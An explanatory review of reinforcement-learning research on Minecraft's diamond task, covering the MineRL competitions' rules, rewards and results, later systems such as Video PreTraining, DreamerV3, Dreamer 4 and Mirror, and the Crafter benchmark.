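*NeurIPS 2019 Competition* (Guss, Codel and colleagues, 2021) calls the task ObtainDiamond. The agent starts with nothing at a random spot in a newly generated world. The attempt ends when the agent gets a diamond, dies or has taken 18,000 steps, or 15 minutes of play at one step per tick. The agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel image and a count of the relevant items it is carrying.

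Crafting is simpler for the agent than for a person, who has to arrange the materials in a grid with the mouse. The agent chooses a single action, such as "craft wooden pickaxe". If it has the materials and is near a crafting table, the pickaxe appears in its inventory.

Guss and colleagues ran a public Minecraft server to collect demonstrations. Players chose a task and received in-game currency in proportion to their reward. In ordinary survival mode, the server instead paid them for time played, to avoid imposing a goal. The resulting MineRL dataset has 60 million observation-action pairs from 1,002 player sessions. The software saved the messages between each player's game and the server, so the team could replay a session and redraw it with different textures or lighting.

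Their first experiments showed how much agents needed these recordings. In the easiest task, the agent stands in a forest with an iron axe and earns a point per log, up to 64. The median person scored 64, and a random agent scored 3.8. A deep Q-network (DQN), a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, did about as well as the random agent after about 12 million ticks of practice. Behavioural cloning averaged 43.9, but its results varied widely.

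### What were the rules for?

The organisers wanted methods that learn from little experience. OpenAI's agents for the game Dota 2 had practised for the equivalent of more than 11,000 years. Few laboratories could afford that much computing, and no robot could practise for that long. MineRL entrants could use the recordings plus 8 million steps in the game, or about 111 hours, which is enough for 444 attempts if each runs to the time limit.

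In the final round, teams handed in their training code, and the organisers trained each agent from scratch on fixed hardware so that no team could win by using a bigger computer or undeclared extra training. The 2019 organisers also deleted every file larger than 4 megabytes to prevent teams from hiding a trained network in the code. They trained the finalists' agents with altered actions and textures that no team had seen, so a program written to look for the usual brown of tree trunks would fail.

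The ban on hand-coded behaviour was the hardest rule to enforce. Milani and colleagues admit that in 2019 teams put a lot of effort into using their knowledge of Minecraft to redesign the set of actions. Guss, Castro and colleagues (2021) therefore tightened the rules and gave examples in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*. An agent could earn a bonus for seeing something new, but not for approaching objects that looked like trees. Teams couldn't add an action such as walking forward for two seconds. A controller could switch between policies when the agent picked up a certain item, but only if the controller had learned to do so.

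The organisers also made the actions unreadable, using a method that Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021) describe in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*. One network, g, turns each action x into 64 numbers between −1 and 1, and a second network, f, turns the numbers back into an action. Training minimises the difference between f(g(x)) and x, with a penalty whenever either network's output leaves its permitted range. The agent outputs 64 numbers z, and the game carries out f(z). Nearly any z gives a valid action, but a programmer looking at the numbers can't tell whether they mean "jump" or "craft a furnace". The organisers encoded the inventory in the same way and changed the encoding for the final. They didn't encode the image because they wanted agents to learn from pixels.

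Teams soon found a general way to get a short list of actions back. They used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the encoded actions in the human recordings into groups of similar ones, and let the agent choose among the groups. One 2020 team used 120 groups, and another used 150 after finding that fewer groups lost some rare but important actions. The rules allowed this because nobody had to know what any group meant.

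Some knowledge of Minecraft still influenced the entries. Guss, Milani and colleagues concede that entrants knew which game they would face and chose methods to suit it, especially ones that split the task into stages.

### The reward table

The competition organisers added rewards for the items leading up to the diamond "due to the difficulty of the task", as Guss and colleagues put it. The amounts stayed the same in all three years, and the agent could earn each reward only once per attempt.

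| Item | Reward | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 19 |
| Stone | 16 | 35 |
| Furnace | 32 | 67 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 99 |
| Iron ore | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 291 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 1,571 |

A team's score was its agent's average total over 100 or 200 attempts. Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022) say in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* that the steep increase in rewards was meant to prevent specification gaming, because an agent that often came close to a diamond would beat one that was merely very reliable at collecting logs and planks. The increase also made averages sensitive to luck. An agent that found a diamond once in 100 attempts and scored nothing in the other 99 would have averaged 15.71, enough for third place in the 2021 research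 track.

An average score is easier to interpret alongside counts of individual items. In *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues (2020) retrained the 2019 winner without the contest's limits and ran it 1,000 times. It got a log in 859 attempts, a stone pickaxe in 642, iron ore in 96 and an iron pickaxe in 12, but never a diamond. Its average score was 57.7, and the 12 iron pickaxes contributed only 3 points of that. Most attempts ended with a stone pickaxe and no furnace, for a total of 67 points.

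### Three years of results

| Contest | Winning team | Average score | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | CDS | 61.61 | None |
| 2020 | HelloWorld, after a disqualification | 39.55 | None |
| 2021, research track | X3 | 76.97 | None |
| 2021, intro track | WinOrGoHome | 645.55 | 21 in 100 attempts |

The 2019 contest drew more than 1,000 registered participants and 662 submissions. The best agent sometimes got as far as an iron pickaxe.

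Scores fell in 2020, when teams could no longer read the actions. The top nine averaged 16.42, down from 25.84. The organisers later disqualified the winning team, cit-ec.de, for breaking the rules, and HelloWorld moved up to first. Until then, cit-ec.de had seemed to be the exception to the fall, coming fifth in the first round with 6.40 and then winning the final with 72.51. Guss, Milani and colleagues wrote their account before the disqualification, so it still gives 72.51 as the winning score.

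X3, a team from the Chinese company Tencent, won the 2021 research track with an average of 76.97 points. WinOrGoHome came second with 22.97. X3 also scored higher than the 2019 winner, even though that team had worked with readable actions, but its average was below the 99 points given for completing everything up to the stone pickaxe.

### How did the winners train their agents?

The main winners all used hierarchical reinforcement learning, which splits a long task into stages, trains a policy for each, and switches between them using another policy or a fixed order. In the fullest version of the 2019 winner's method, Skrynnik and colleagues find the stages from the order in which items appear in a recorded player's inventory. If a player gets six logs, then 24 planks, then a crafting table, the policy for the first stage only has to learn to get logs.

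Each of these policies relies on the reward estimates Q(s, a) of Q-learning. The agent stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Skrynnik and colleagues put human demonstrations in a second buffer and, when training on them, also reduce

maxₐ [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

where a_E is the action the person took, and l is 0 for that action and 0.4 for any other. This quantity reaches zero only when the person's action scores at least 0.4 higher than every alternative, so the agent starts out by imitating.

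Imitation becomes a handicap later, partly because people turn the camera smoothly and the agent can only turn it in fixed steps. The method therefore reduces the share of demonstrations in the training samples. In the simplest schedule, the share at attempt k is

1 − min(1, k/d)

so if d is 50, half of the samples are human at attempt 25 and none are from attempt 50. On the log-collecting task, an agent trained this way scored 62, compared with 49 for one that kept using the demonstrations. An improved version with some manual changes to the order of stages averaged 104.3 on the full task, and in 1,000 attempts it got one diamond. This was after the 2019 contest, with no limit on training.

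Teams that relied mostly on copying human play also did well. The 2019 runner-up scored 42.41 without practising in the game during training (Amiranashvili, Dorka and colleagues, 2020, *Scaling Imitation Learning in Minecraft*). Scheller, Schraner and Vogel came third with 40.80. They first trained a network to predict human actions, then improved it by reinforcement learning while trying to keep it from forgetting what it had copied (2020, *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft*). Plain behavioural cloning came fifth with 17.90, but Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki found that the result depended heavily on when they stopped training (2020, *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning*). The team that won the organisers' prize for using no human data scored 7.87.

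Mao, Wang and colleagues (2021), who built HelloWorld's agent, complain in *SEIHAI* that the leading 2019 methods included many hand-made actions or rules that wouldn't work in a new environment. They trained a policy for each stage, trying several algorithms and keeping the best, and trained another policy to choose which stage's policy to use.

X3's agent followed the same plan. Lin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *JueWu-MC*, give the method for each of its seven stages and the proportion of attempts that completed the stage after reaching it:

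| Stage | Method | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Reinforcement learning guided by demonstrations | 92% |
| Wooden pickaxe | Majority vote of ten cloned policies | 96% |
| Stone | Q-learning from demonstrations only | 96% |
| Stone pickaxe and furnace | Random choice among three groups of actions | 87% |
| Iron ore | Reinforcement learning with a bonus | 46% |
| Iron pickaxe | Random choice among three groups of actions | 11% |
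| Diamond | Same as for iron ore | 0% |

For the wooden pickaxe, the team kept only the recordings in which people followed the most common order of crafting steps. Cloning a policy from recordings of people acting differently in the same situation might have taught it a mixture of their actions. The bonus for iron ore came from a network trained to distinguish situations in the agent's successful attempts from those in its failures. The agent received a small reward when the network's confidence that a situation belonged to a success was above 90%, and an equal penalty when its confidence in a failure was above 90%.

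Clustering had cut the choices in the two random stages to three, and the team found, rather surprisingly, that picking among them at random made a furnace about as reliably as imitation did. Crafting had looked difficult because the agent had to find one useful action among a huge number, but it needed no skill once there were only three.

Multiplying the success rates together gives about 74 in 100 attempts that would complete the stone tools, 34 that would find iron ore and 4 that would make an iron pickaxe. The average score would then be about 114, so the rates probably come from the team's own tests, where the agent scored above 100, and not from the official final. Lin and colleagues blame the lower official score on an update to the MineRL software.

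The SneakySquids team took third place in 2021, with an average score of 14.35, using a network that began as GPT-2, a language model trained on text. The team trained it further to predict players' actions and found that it learned faster and scored higher than a similar network that hadn't been trained on text. This was two years before language models became a common way to play Minecraft.

### What changed when teams could write their own rules?

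In the 2021 intro track, teams could read the actions, program any behaviour and train for as long as their resources allowed. WinOrGoHome, a team from the games company NetEase, designed 20 actions, blocked some of them when they would be useless, and wrote a more detailed reward function. It used no hierarchy. Its agent trained for about 2.5 billion ticks, which is roughly four years of play and 312 times the research track's allowance. According to Kanervisto and colleagues, one copy of MineRL runs at no more than 300 steps per second, so a single copy would have needed over three months.

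The 21 diamonds account for 215 of the team's 645.55 points. To average the remaining points, the agent must have made an iron pickaxe in at least 55 of the 100 attempts.

X3 also entered this track and came second with a score of 442.38. Its agent learned to chop down trees, but the team programmed everything else by hand, such as attacking until a new item appears in the inventory. A simple colour test helped the agent recognise certain blocks and avoid dying. The agent made an iron pickaxe in 70% of its attempts and found a diamond in 10%.

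The same two teams had scored 22.97 and 76.97 under the research rules. WinOrGoHome changed the actions, the reward and the amount of practice at once, so we can't tell from its result which change mattered most. X3's entry is more informative because hand-written rules handled nearly everything that learning had failed to do. Kanervisto and colleagues point out that a single if-then statement is enough to craft an item once the agent has the materials. Finding a tree and walking to it is much harder to program, and learning did better there.

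They also explain that crafting was so hard to learn because an agent needs to make a wooden pickaxe only once per attempt, after placing a crafting table and looking at it. Eight million steps allow 444 full-length attempts, so the agent can earn that reward at most 444 times, and it does so far less often while it is still learning. They think the research allowance may have been too strict for high scores. That may be true of most entrants, but X3's agent passed 100 points in the team's own tests after only 2.5 million steps, so a lack of practice may not have held it back.

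### What did the milestone rewards give away?

The research agents never obtained a diamond, so they would have learned nothing from their own practice if the reward had still been a single point for getting one. The milestones gave them something to learn from by building Minecraft's technology tree into the reward. This meant the organisers supplied most of the order of the steps, which they had forbidden teams to program.

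HelloWorld and two other 2020 finalists used the milestone rewards to divide the task into stages, according to how much reward a player had collected. X3 treated each event that earned a reward as a skill, kept the slow ones as separate stages and merged the quick ones. WinOrGoHome's research agent received its current reward as an extra observation, which helped it track its progress. One 2021 team, JBR_HSE, ignored the milestones and divided the recordings into equal lengths of time. It scored 10.33, but its method differed from X3's in so many other ways that comparing their scores is hardly a fair test of how to divide the recordings.

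The milestones rewarded agents for getting a log, but the agents still had to learn what a tree looks like and how long to hit it from demonstrations and practice. The contests are therefore good evidence that learning agents can cross short gaps between rewards when they have recordings of people doing the same thing, but much weaker evidence about long gaps.

The longest gap between rewards comes after the iron pickaxe, when the agent has to dig down and search for a diamond. X3 scored 0% at this stage, but only about 4% of its attempts got that far, so it had few chances to find one. Later agents did find diamonds, after far more practice.

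A list of milestones works for the diamond task because the agent needs nearly every item on the list to get a diamond, and the game records each one. There is no such list for building a village house, a task in the sister competition, BASALT.

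## How did agents later learn to get diamonds?

No agent in the main MineRL contests found a diamond. Three later systems did, under different conditions. OpenAI's Video PreTraining (2022) learned from 70,000 hours of online video and then practised for the equivalent of more than 20 years. DreamerV3 (2023) used no recordings of people, but its designers made blocks break faster. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned from recordings alone and didn't play the game until its final test.

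### Video PreTraining: working out which keys people pressed

There is plenty of Minecraft video online, but it doesn't show which keys the player pressed, so behavioural cloning can't use it directly. Baker and colleagues paid contractors $20 an hour to play with a program that recorded both the screen and their actions. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that watches a video and infers the player's actions. It estimates

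p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T)

where T is the last frame of the clip. A policy has to choose aₜ from the frames up to t, but the inverse dynamics model can also look at what happened afterwards. If the inventory opens in the next frame, the player has probably just pressed E. Predicting that keypress in advance would mean guessing what the player intended to do. On recordings it hadn't seen, the model got 90.6% of keypresses right and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movements.

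The team then searched the web for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours of video. A filter removed footage that came from other game modes or showed channel logos or the player's face, which left about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model predicted the actions in these videos, and the team used them to train a policy by behavioural cloning. The largest version had half a billion parameters and took nine days to train on 720 GPUs.

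Paying contractors to record 70,000 hours would have cost $1.4 million. The recordings used for the published results cost about $90,000, and later tests suggested that $2,000 worth would have been enough for most of those results.

The cloned policy had no particular goal. It chopped down trees, hunted animals, swam, and climbed by jumping and placing blocks under itself. In an hour of play it made an average of 0.19 crafting tables, compared with 5.44 for the contractors, and it never got as far as making tools.

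The team then trained the agent further on about 420 hours of recordings in which contractors had ten minutes to build a basic house. Afterward, the agent made 59 times as many planks as before and made wooden and stone tools for the first time. Many contractors had spent their first two minutes making such tools, so the agent had many examples to copy. Further training on online videos of people starting new worlds had a smaller effect. The agent made 6.1 times as many planks and learned no new skills.

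Baker and colleagues measured the effect of the house recordings by counting items such as planks and pickaxes. The counts are good evidence that recordings of a hard-to-specify task can teach useful skills along the way, but they don't show whether the agent built a decent house. OpenAI released the trained policy, which gave later BASALT entrants a starting point.

### Keeping skills the agent hasn't needed yet

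The team added reinforcement learning for the diamond task. The agent earned points for 15 kinds of item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, including 1/8 of a point per log for up to eight logs, 4 points for an iron pickaxe and 8/3 points for every diamond. It made about 1.4 million ten-minute attempts over six days, using 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs. This stage used a policy half the size of the largest one to save computing.

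Reinforcement learning can destroy skills before the agent has had a chance to use them. The cloned policy had seen people smelt iron, for instance, but an agent that is still learning to collect wood earns nothing for knowing how to use a furnace, and training may overwrite that knowledge. The team therefore added a penalty for drifting from the original policy π₀:

penalty = ρ · Σₐ π₀(a) · log [π₀(a) / π(a)]

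The sum is zero when the new policy π gives every action the same probability as π₀, and grows when π gives low probability to actions that were likely under π₀. The weight ρ started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% after each of roughly 4,000 rounds of training, so it ended at about 0.027. By then the agent was much freer to depart from human habits if doing so earned more reward.

The penalty also changed how the agent explored. Reinforcement learning often includes a bonus for acting randomly, which helps an agent find rewards by chance. OpenAI's agent instead defaulted to doing what a person might do.

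The team tested how much each part of the method mattered:

| Starting policy | Penalty for drifting | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | No | Some sticks from broken leaves, but no reliable supply of logs |
| General cloned policy | Yes | Iron ore and a furnace, but no smelted iron |
| Policy trained further on early-game videos | No | Crafting table |
| Policy trained further on early-game videos | Yes | Diamond pickaxe |

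The full method made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of attempts, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Contractors with the same goal managed 57%, 15% and 12%. The agent was at least as good as people at finding a diamond, but much worse at making the pickaxe afterwards. People who found diamonds then made the pickaxe about four times in five, compared with about one time in eight for the agent. The agent's results come from a single training run of each version, because repeating the runs would have cost too much.

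In preliminary tests, the team also tried starting from the house-building policy. It learned faster at first, but the early-game policy overtook it after 800,000 attempts.

Even with so many items rewarded, pursuing the next reward could set the agent back. The quickest way to earn points for cobblestone is to dig straight down as soon as the wooden pickaxe is ready. But this leaves the crafting table on the surface, and the agent needs it to make the next tool, the stone pickaxe.

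### DreamerV3: practising on predictions

DreamerV3 learned without recordings to copy. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues designed it as a general algorithm and used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots (*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, 2023). *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*.

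The algorithm trains three networks at once. The first is a world model, which predicts what happens next so that the agent can practise on its predictions. It compresses each observation into a short code zₜ and keeps a running memory hₜ:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The world model uses this memory to predict the next code, the reward and whether the attempt will continue. It can take its own predicted code as input, so it can keep predicting without the game. The second network, the actor, is the agent's policy. The third, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from any situation.

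The actor practises by continuing from a moment in the agent's real play for 15 predicted steps. If its actions lead to better results than the critic predicted, training makes them more likely. Fifteen steps last only three-quarters of a second in Minecraft, so the agent relies on the critic to estimate whether it is getting closer to anything useful. Meanwhile, the agent keeps playing the real game, which provides new experience for all three networks.

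DreamerV3 earned rewards for the same 12 items as agents in the MineRL contests, but each item was worth one point. It also lost 0.01 points when its health dropped by a heart and gained 0.01 when it recovered one. The agent received a 64-by-64-pixel image, its inventory, and the largest number of each item it had held so far. From those maximums, it could tell which rewards it had already collected.

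The designers kept MineRL's simplified crafting, cut the choices to 25 actions and made blocks break within a few steps. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* justifies the faster breaking on the grounds that an agent acting at random would almost never hold down the attack button long enough, the same problem Baker and colleagues describe with logs. The designers add that holding down a button isn't what makes Minecraft an interesting challenge. That is reasonable, but holding down the button was one of the main things OpenAI's agent had to learn from people.

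All ten DreamerV3 training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. Three other reinforcement learning algorithms, trained with the same rewards in the same modified game, found none. Each DreamerV3 run took about nine days on a single GPU.

Hafner and colleagues report that by the end of training, DreamerV3 found a diamond in only 0.4% of its attempts, which lasted up to 30 minutes each. Every training run still found a diamond because it included thousands of attempts. Scientific American (2025) gives Hafner's estimate that DreamerV3 needs around nine days of continuous play to find a diamond, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for an expert. But the program ran 64 copies of the game at once, and 100 million steps at normal speed come to about 58 days of play.

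DreamerV3's achievement was finding diamonds with settings not tuned for Minecraft. WinOrGoHome's agent had found them far more often in 2021, but it had trained for 25 times as many steps, with a reward written for finding diamonds.

### Dreamer 4: learning without playing

An agent that learns by trial and error makes a lot of errors, which is a problem if it controls a robot. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, therefore set themselves the task of getting a diamond without any play during training. Their system, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of OpenAI's contractor recordings. It saw only the screen, used the mouse and keyboard, and had to break blocks at normal speed. Training had three stages:

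1. A world model learned to predict the next frame of video from earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. The system learned to copy what players did while completing 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace. It also learned to predict the reward for each task, using the item events that OpenAI's software had logged.
3. The policy practised inside the world model, starting from moments in the recordings. The reward predictor supplied its score, and a penalty kept it close to the copied policy.

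This only works if the world model reproduces the rules of the game. To test it, Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside it while the network generated each frame from the mouse and keyboard input. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, including building a wall and riding a boat. In the best rival world model, the player completed five, and placing a few blocks tended to make large structures appear. But Dreamer 4's world model keeps only the last 9.6 seconds of play in its context, and items in the inventory sometimes change by themselves.

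The world model needed few recorded actions. When the team kept the actions for only 100 hours of the recordings, the model's predictions still gained 85% as much from them as from the full set on one measure of image accuracy, and 100% as much on another. In a separate test, the team trained the model with actions from Minecraft's ordinary world but only video from the Nether and the End. It could still predict the effects of actions fairly well in those two places.

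In the final test, the agent followed a fixed list of 25 instructions. The list began with ten logs, 20 planks and a crafting table, worked up through the tools, and ended with mining diamonds. The team ran each version of the agent 1,000 times for an hour:

| Version | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning only | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Behavioural cloning with instructions | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
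| Cloning on top of the world model, no instructions | 38.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Cloning on top of the world model, with instructions | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Full Dreamer 4 | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

The agent got seven diamonds when it practised inside the world model and none when it didn't. But the instructions had an even larger effect on the iron pickaxe, raising its success rate from 0.1% to 16.9%. They told the agent what to make next, so it didn't have to remember or work out its place in the technology tree.

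Hafner and colleagues say that Dreamer 4 substantially outperforms OpenAI's offline agent while using a hundredth of the data. This is true of the policy that OpenAI trained by cloning alone, which made no pickaxes in their tests. But the OpenAI agent that also practised in the game found diamonds far more often than Dreamer 4.

### The three systems compared

| | Video PreTraining | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
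|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings of people | 1,962 hours with actions, about 70,000 hours of online video without | None | 2,541 hours with actions |
| Practice in the game | About 1.4 million ten-minute attempts | 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours | None |
| Computing | 720 GPUs for 9 days for the largest cloned policy, then 80 GPUs for 6 days of practice | 1 GPU for 9 days | 256 to 1,024 of Google's AI chips |
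| Changes to the game | Very few | Faster block breaking, simplified crafting, 25 actions | Very few |
| Item rewards | Points for 15 kinds of item | One point for each of 12 items | Success or failure on 20 tasks |
| Length of an attempt | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes, ending at death | 60 minutes |
| Attempts with a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The percentages in the last row aren't directly comparable. Dreamer 4 had six times as long per attempt as OpenAI's agent, and both could continue after dying, unlike DreamerV3, which also had the easiest version of the game. These differences don't explain OpenAI's lead, since its agent had the shortest attempts and played at nearly full difficulty, but it also had by far the most video and practice.

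Of the three agents, only DreamerV3 learned without recordings of players, but people still helped it. They chose the 12 items that would earn points, and they removed the need to hold down a button for seconds at a time, which OpenAI's agent and Dreamer 4 learned to do by copying players.

### Can an agent find diamonds without item rewards?

A reward for a diamond alone would have been nearly useless to DreamerV3, even if it had found one by luck. DreamerV3 discounts future rewards by a factor (γ) of 0.997 per step, so a reward a minute away counts for about 3% of its value, and one ten minutes away for about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of its value. OpenAI used 0.999, which leaves about six millionths of the value after ten minutes. With rewards for logs, planks and pickaxes, the next reward is usually much closer.

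By late 2026, language-model agents had gone well beyond diamonds, and one team of them had finished the game (*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, 2026). Other researchers continued to train agents on video. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) presented Mirror, which found diamonds without any item rewards. Its main part is a video model that learned from OpenAI's recordings to predict what a good player's screen would show next. A second network then works out which actions would make the real screen match the prediction.

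The best version of Mirror learned this second step from about 3,000 hours of recorded actions, without ever practising in the game. It found diamonds in seven of 128 hour-long attempts, or 5.5%. Dreamer 4 had found them in seven of 1,000 attempts, or 0.7%. Mirror was clearly better, though the exact ratio between the two rates is uncertain with so few successes.

Another version of Mirror used no recorded actions. Its second network began with random guesses and learned by playing. Even when an action failed to produce the predicted frame, the network learned what that action did. If the agent got stuck in front of a tree, the video model kept predicting that the tree would break, and the agent kept trying until a random variation in its actions worked. After about 140 hours of play, it made an iron pickaxe in 15.6% of attempts. DreamerV3 did so in 1.7% with the same amount of practice,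 although it had item rewards and an easier game. Ryu and colleagues found that Mirror kept a large lead when they limited it to DreamerV3's shorter attempts, which end at the first death.

This version never found a diamond. Its mistakes often led to situations that human players rarely get into, and the video model had learned little about how to recover from them. Its training data included only a few hours of play for each of the later steps.

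Mirror also had help with the technology tree. The video model couldn't plan an hour ahead, so Ryu and colleagues wrote rules that chose its next goal based on the agent's inventory and health. These rules gave Mirror much of the information that the other systems got from item rewards.

In another experiment, the team replaced the video model with an expert agent playing ahead in a second copy of the game. Mirror saw the expert's screen but not its actions, and found its first diamonds after about 80 hours of practice. The expert was OpenAI's reinforcement learning agent, which had learned from item rewards.

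## What can Crafter, a small two-dimensional game, measure?

Before leading the DreamerV3 project, Danijar Hafner built Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in which agents could train faster than in Minecraft. Its technology tree is much like Minecraft's, and a standard training run takes less than a day on one GPU. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) tested agents in Crafter with and without a reward. The runs without a reward matter most for underspecified goals, because they show what an agent does when it has not been given a goal.

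### The game and its 22 achievements

Crafter generates a new world for every episode, a grid of 64 by 64 cells containing grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The agent sees a small picture of the nine-by-seven cells around it, with its inventory underneath. It has 17 actions, including four moves, sleeping, a general action for hitting or picking up whatever is in front of it, and a separate action for each item it can craft or place.

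The character has to eat, drink and sleep, and zombies and skeletons attack it. An episode ends when the character's health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps. Hafner wanted this constant pressure because in many earlier test games an agent could survive by doing nothing.

In each episode, the agent earns one point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements. It also loses 0.1 points for each health point it loses and gains 0.1 for each one it recovers. Collecting a sapling is easy, but mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, as in Minecraft, and eating a plant requires growing a sapling for hundreds of steps while keeping monsters away. Agents train for one million steps in total.

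### Why rare achievements count for more

If sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent completes achievement i, and N is 22, the Crafter score is

S = exp[(1/N) Σᵢ ln(1 + sᵢ)] − 1

This is a geometric mean. Adding 1 to each percentage keeps a single zero from reducing the whole score to zero.

Suppose agent A completes 11 achievements in every episode and never completes the other 11, while agent B completes each of the 22 in half of its episodes. Both have an average success rate of 50%, and both earn 11 points per episode, ignoring health. But their scores are very different:

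- Agent A: exp[½ ln 101 + ½ ln 1] − 1 = √101 − 1 ≈ 9%
- Agent B: exp[ln 51] − 1 = 50%

Hafner made this choice because he counts finding a diamond in 1% of episodes instead of none as a real advance, but not collecting wood in 95% instead of 90%. In the formula, the diamond improvement raises 1 + S by about 3.2%, and the wood improvement by about 0.24%.

The drawback is that agents train on a different measure from the one researchers use to judge them. Reinforcement learning doesn't favour B's behaviour over A's, since both earn the same reward. Hafner acknowledges this and notes that an agent with limited capacity may do best by mastering the easy achievements and ignoring the rest.

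### The first results

Hafner recorded 100 games by five expert players and trained three agents with the reward: DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3; PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm; and Rainbow, an improved deep Q-network. Two more agents, Plan2Explore and RND, learned without the reward. The return is the average reward per episode, taken over only the last 100,000 steps of training for the trained agents.

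| Player | Reward during training | Score | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 50.5% | 14.3 |
| DreamerV2 | Yes | 10.0% | 9.0 |
| PPO | Yes | 4.6% | 4.2 |
| Rainbow | Yes | 4.3% | 5.0 |
| Plan2Explore | No | 2.1% | 2.1 |
| RND | No | 2.0% | 0.7 |
| Random actions | No | 1.6% | 2.1 |

None of the agents ever collected iron. DreamerV2 collected stone in 43% of its episodes but made a stone pickaxe in only 0.2%.

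The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the agents. An agent's score covers every episode of its training, including its first attempts, whereas the experts had instructions and several hours of practice before Hafner recorded them. Even so, the experts completed all 22 achievements in only five of the 100 games, found a diamond in 12% and ate a plant they had grown in 8%.

### What does an agent do without a reward?

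RND and Plan2Explore replace the game's reward with a form of curiosity. RND trains one network to imitate a second, randomly initialized network, and rewards the agent for finding images where the imitation is poor, since these are usually unfamiliar. Plan2Explore uses a world model to look for situations from which it expects to learn a lot.

Their success rates on six of the achievements show what curiosity changed:

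| Achievement | Random actions | RND | Plan2Explore | DreamerV2, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink water | 9.3% | 52.1% | 48.7% | 80.0% |
| Collect wood | 24.4% | 49.6% | 46.8% | 92.7% |
| Place a table | 4.4% | 16.7% | 16.3% | 85.7% |
| Collect stone | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 42.7% |
| Plant a sapling | 44.6% | 21.4% | 14.0% | 84.4% |
| Wake up after sleeping | 93.6% | 7.8% | 47.8% | 92.8% |

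The curious agents drank more and made more tables than the random agent, but planted saplings and slept less often. Hafner expected such agents to get bored of a task after doing it a few times, which may explain why they planted less.

Burda and colleagues' curious agents played some Atari games well without a reward. In Crafter, curiosity raised the score only from 1.6% to about 2%, so exploring out of curiosity seems less likely to achieve the goal there than in a game like Breakout, at least within a million steps. But the score measures only the 22 achievements that one designer considered worth doing, so an agent that spent its episodes following lake shores would explore a good deal of the world and score almost nothing.

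In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) showed 24 adults and 26 children a video about the controls, then let them play a slightly easier version of Crafter for up to 20 minutes, with no objective and no visible score. The adults explored better than two kinds of curiosity-driven agent on every measure, including the number of achievements and how much of the map they visited. An agent rewarded for achievements roughly matched the adults on achievements per episode. The agents needed more than 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar results.

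These players knew a lot before they started. About half the adults and three-quarters of the children had played Minecraft, and anyone who has played it will look for a tree without being asked. The controls also included buttons for placing a table and making tools, so players had a fairly strong hint that they should do these things.

Lidayan and colleagues then looked for a formula that might describe what people were doing. One candidate was entropy, which measures how varied a player's experience is:

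H = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

where p(s) is the share of time the player spent in situation s. Another was empowerment, which measures how much the player's choice of action affects what happens next. A character facing open grass with an empty inventory can't change much, but one standing at a table with wood and stone can make several different things. People with higher entropy and empowerment also completed more achievements.

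This evidence about motives is weaker than it may seem, because a "situation" in these calculations includes the contents of the inventory, so a player who makes more tools will almost automatically encounter more situations. Entropy soon levelled off while empowerment kept rising, so Lidayan and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for variety early on and for control later, but they didn't train an agent this way.

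They also transcribed what players said to themselves. Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who voiced goals more often, such as "I need meat!", completed more achievements. The correlation was 0.8, but the sample was tiny and the analysis exploratory. If it holds up, at least some of these children were choosing their own goals, which neither RND nor Plan2Explore does.

### Is Crafter hard, or is a million steps too few?

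*Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) rewrote Crafter so that the game and the learning algorithm could both run on a GPU. The rewritten version, Craftax-Classic, is up to 250 times faster than the original. PPO trained in it for a billion steps in 51 minutes and reached 90% of the maximum reward. A person playing at five steps per second would need more than six years to take that many steps.

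Much of Crafter's difficulty therefore comes from the limit of a million steps. Hafner set the limit to compare algorithms instead of computing budgets, and it makes Crafter mainly a test of sample efficiency. A few achievements stay difficult even with far more practice. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) studied a PPO agent that had practised for 10 billion steps. The agent completed almost everything in each episode but found a diamond in only 35% of episodes, though that is still nearly three times the experts' rate.

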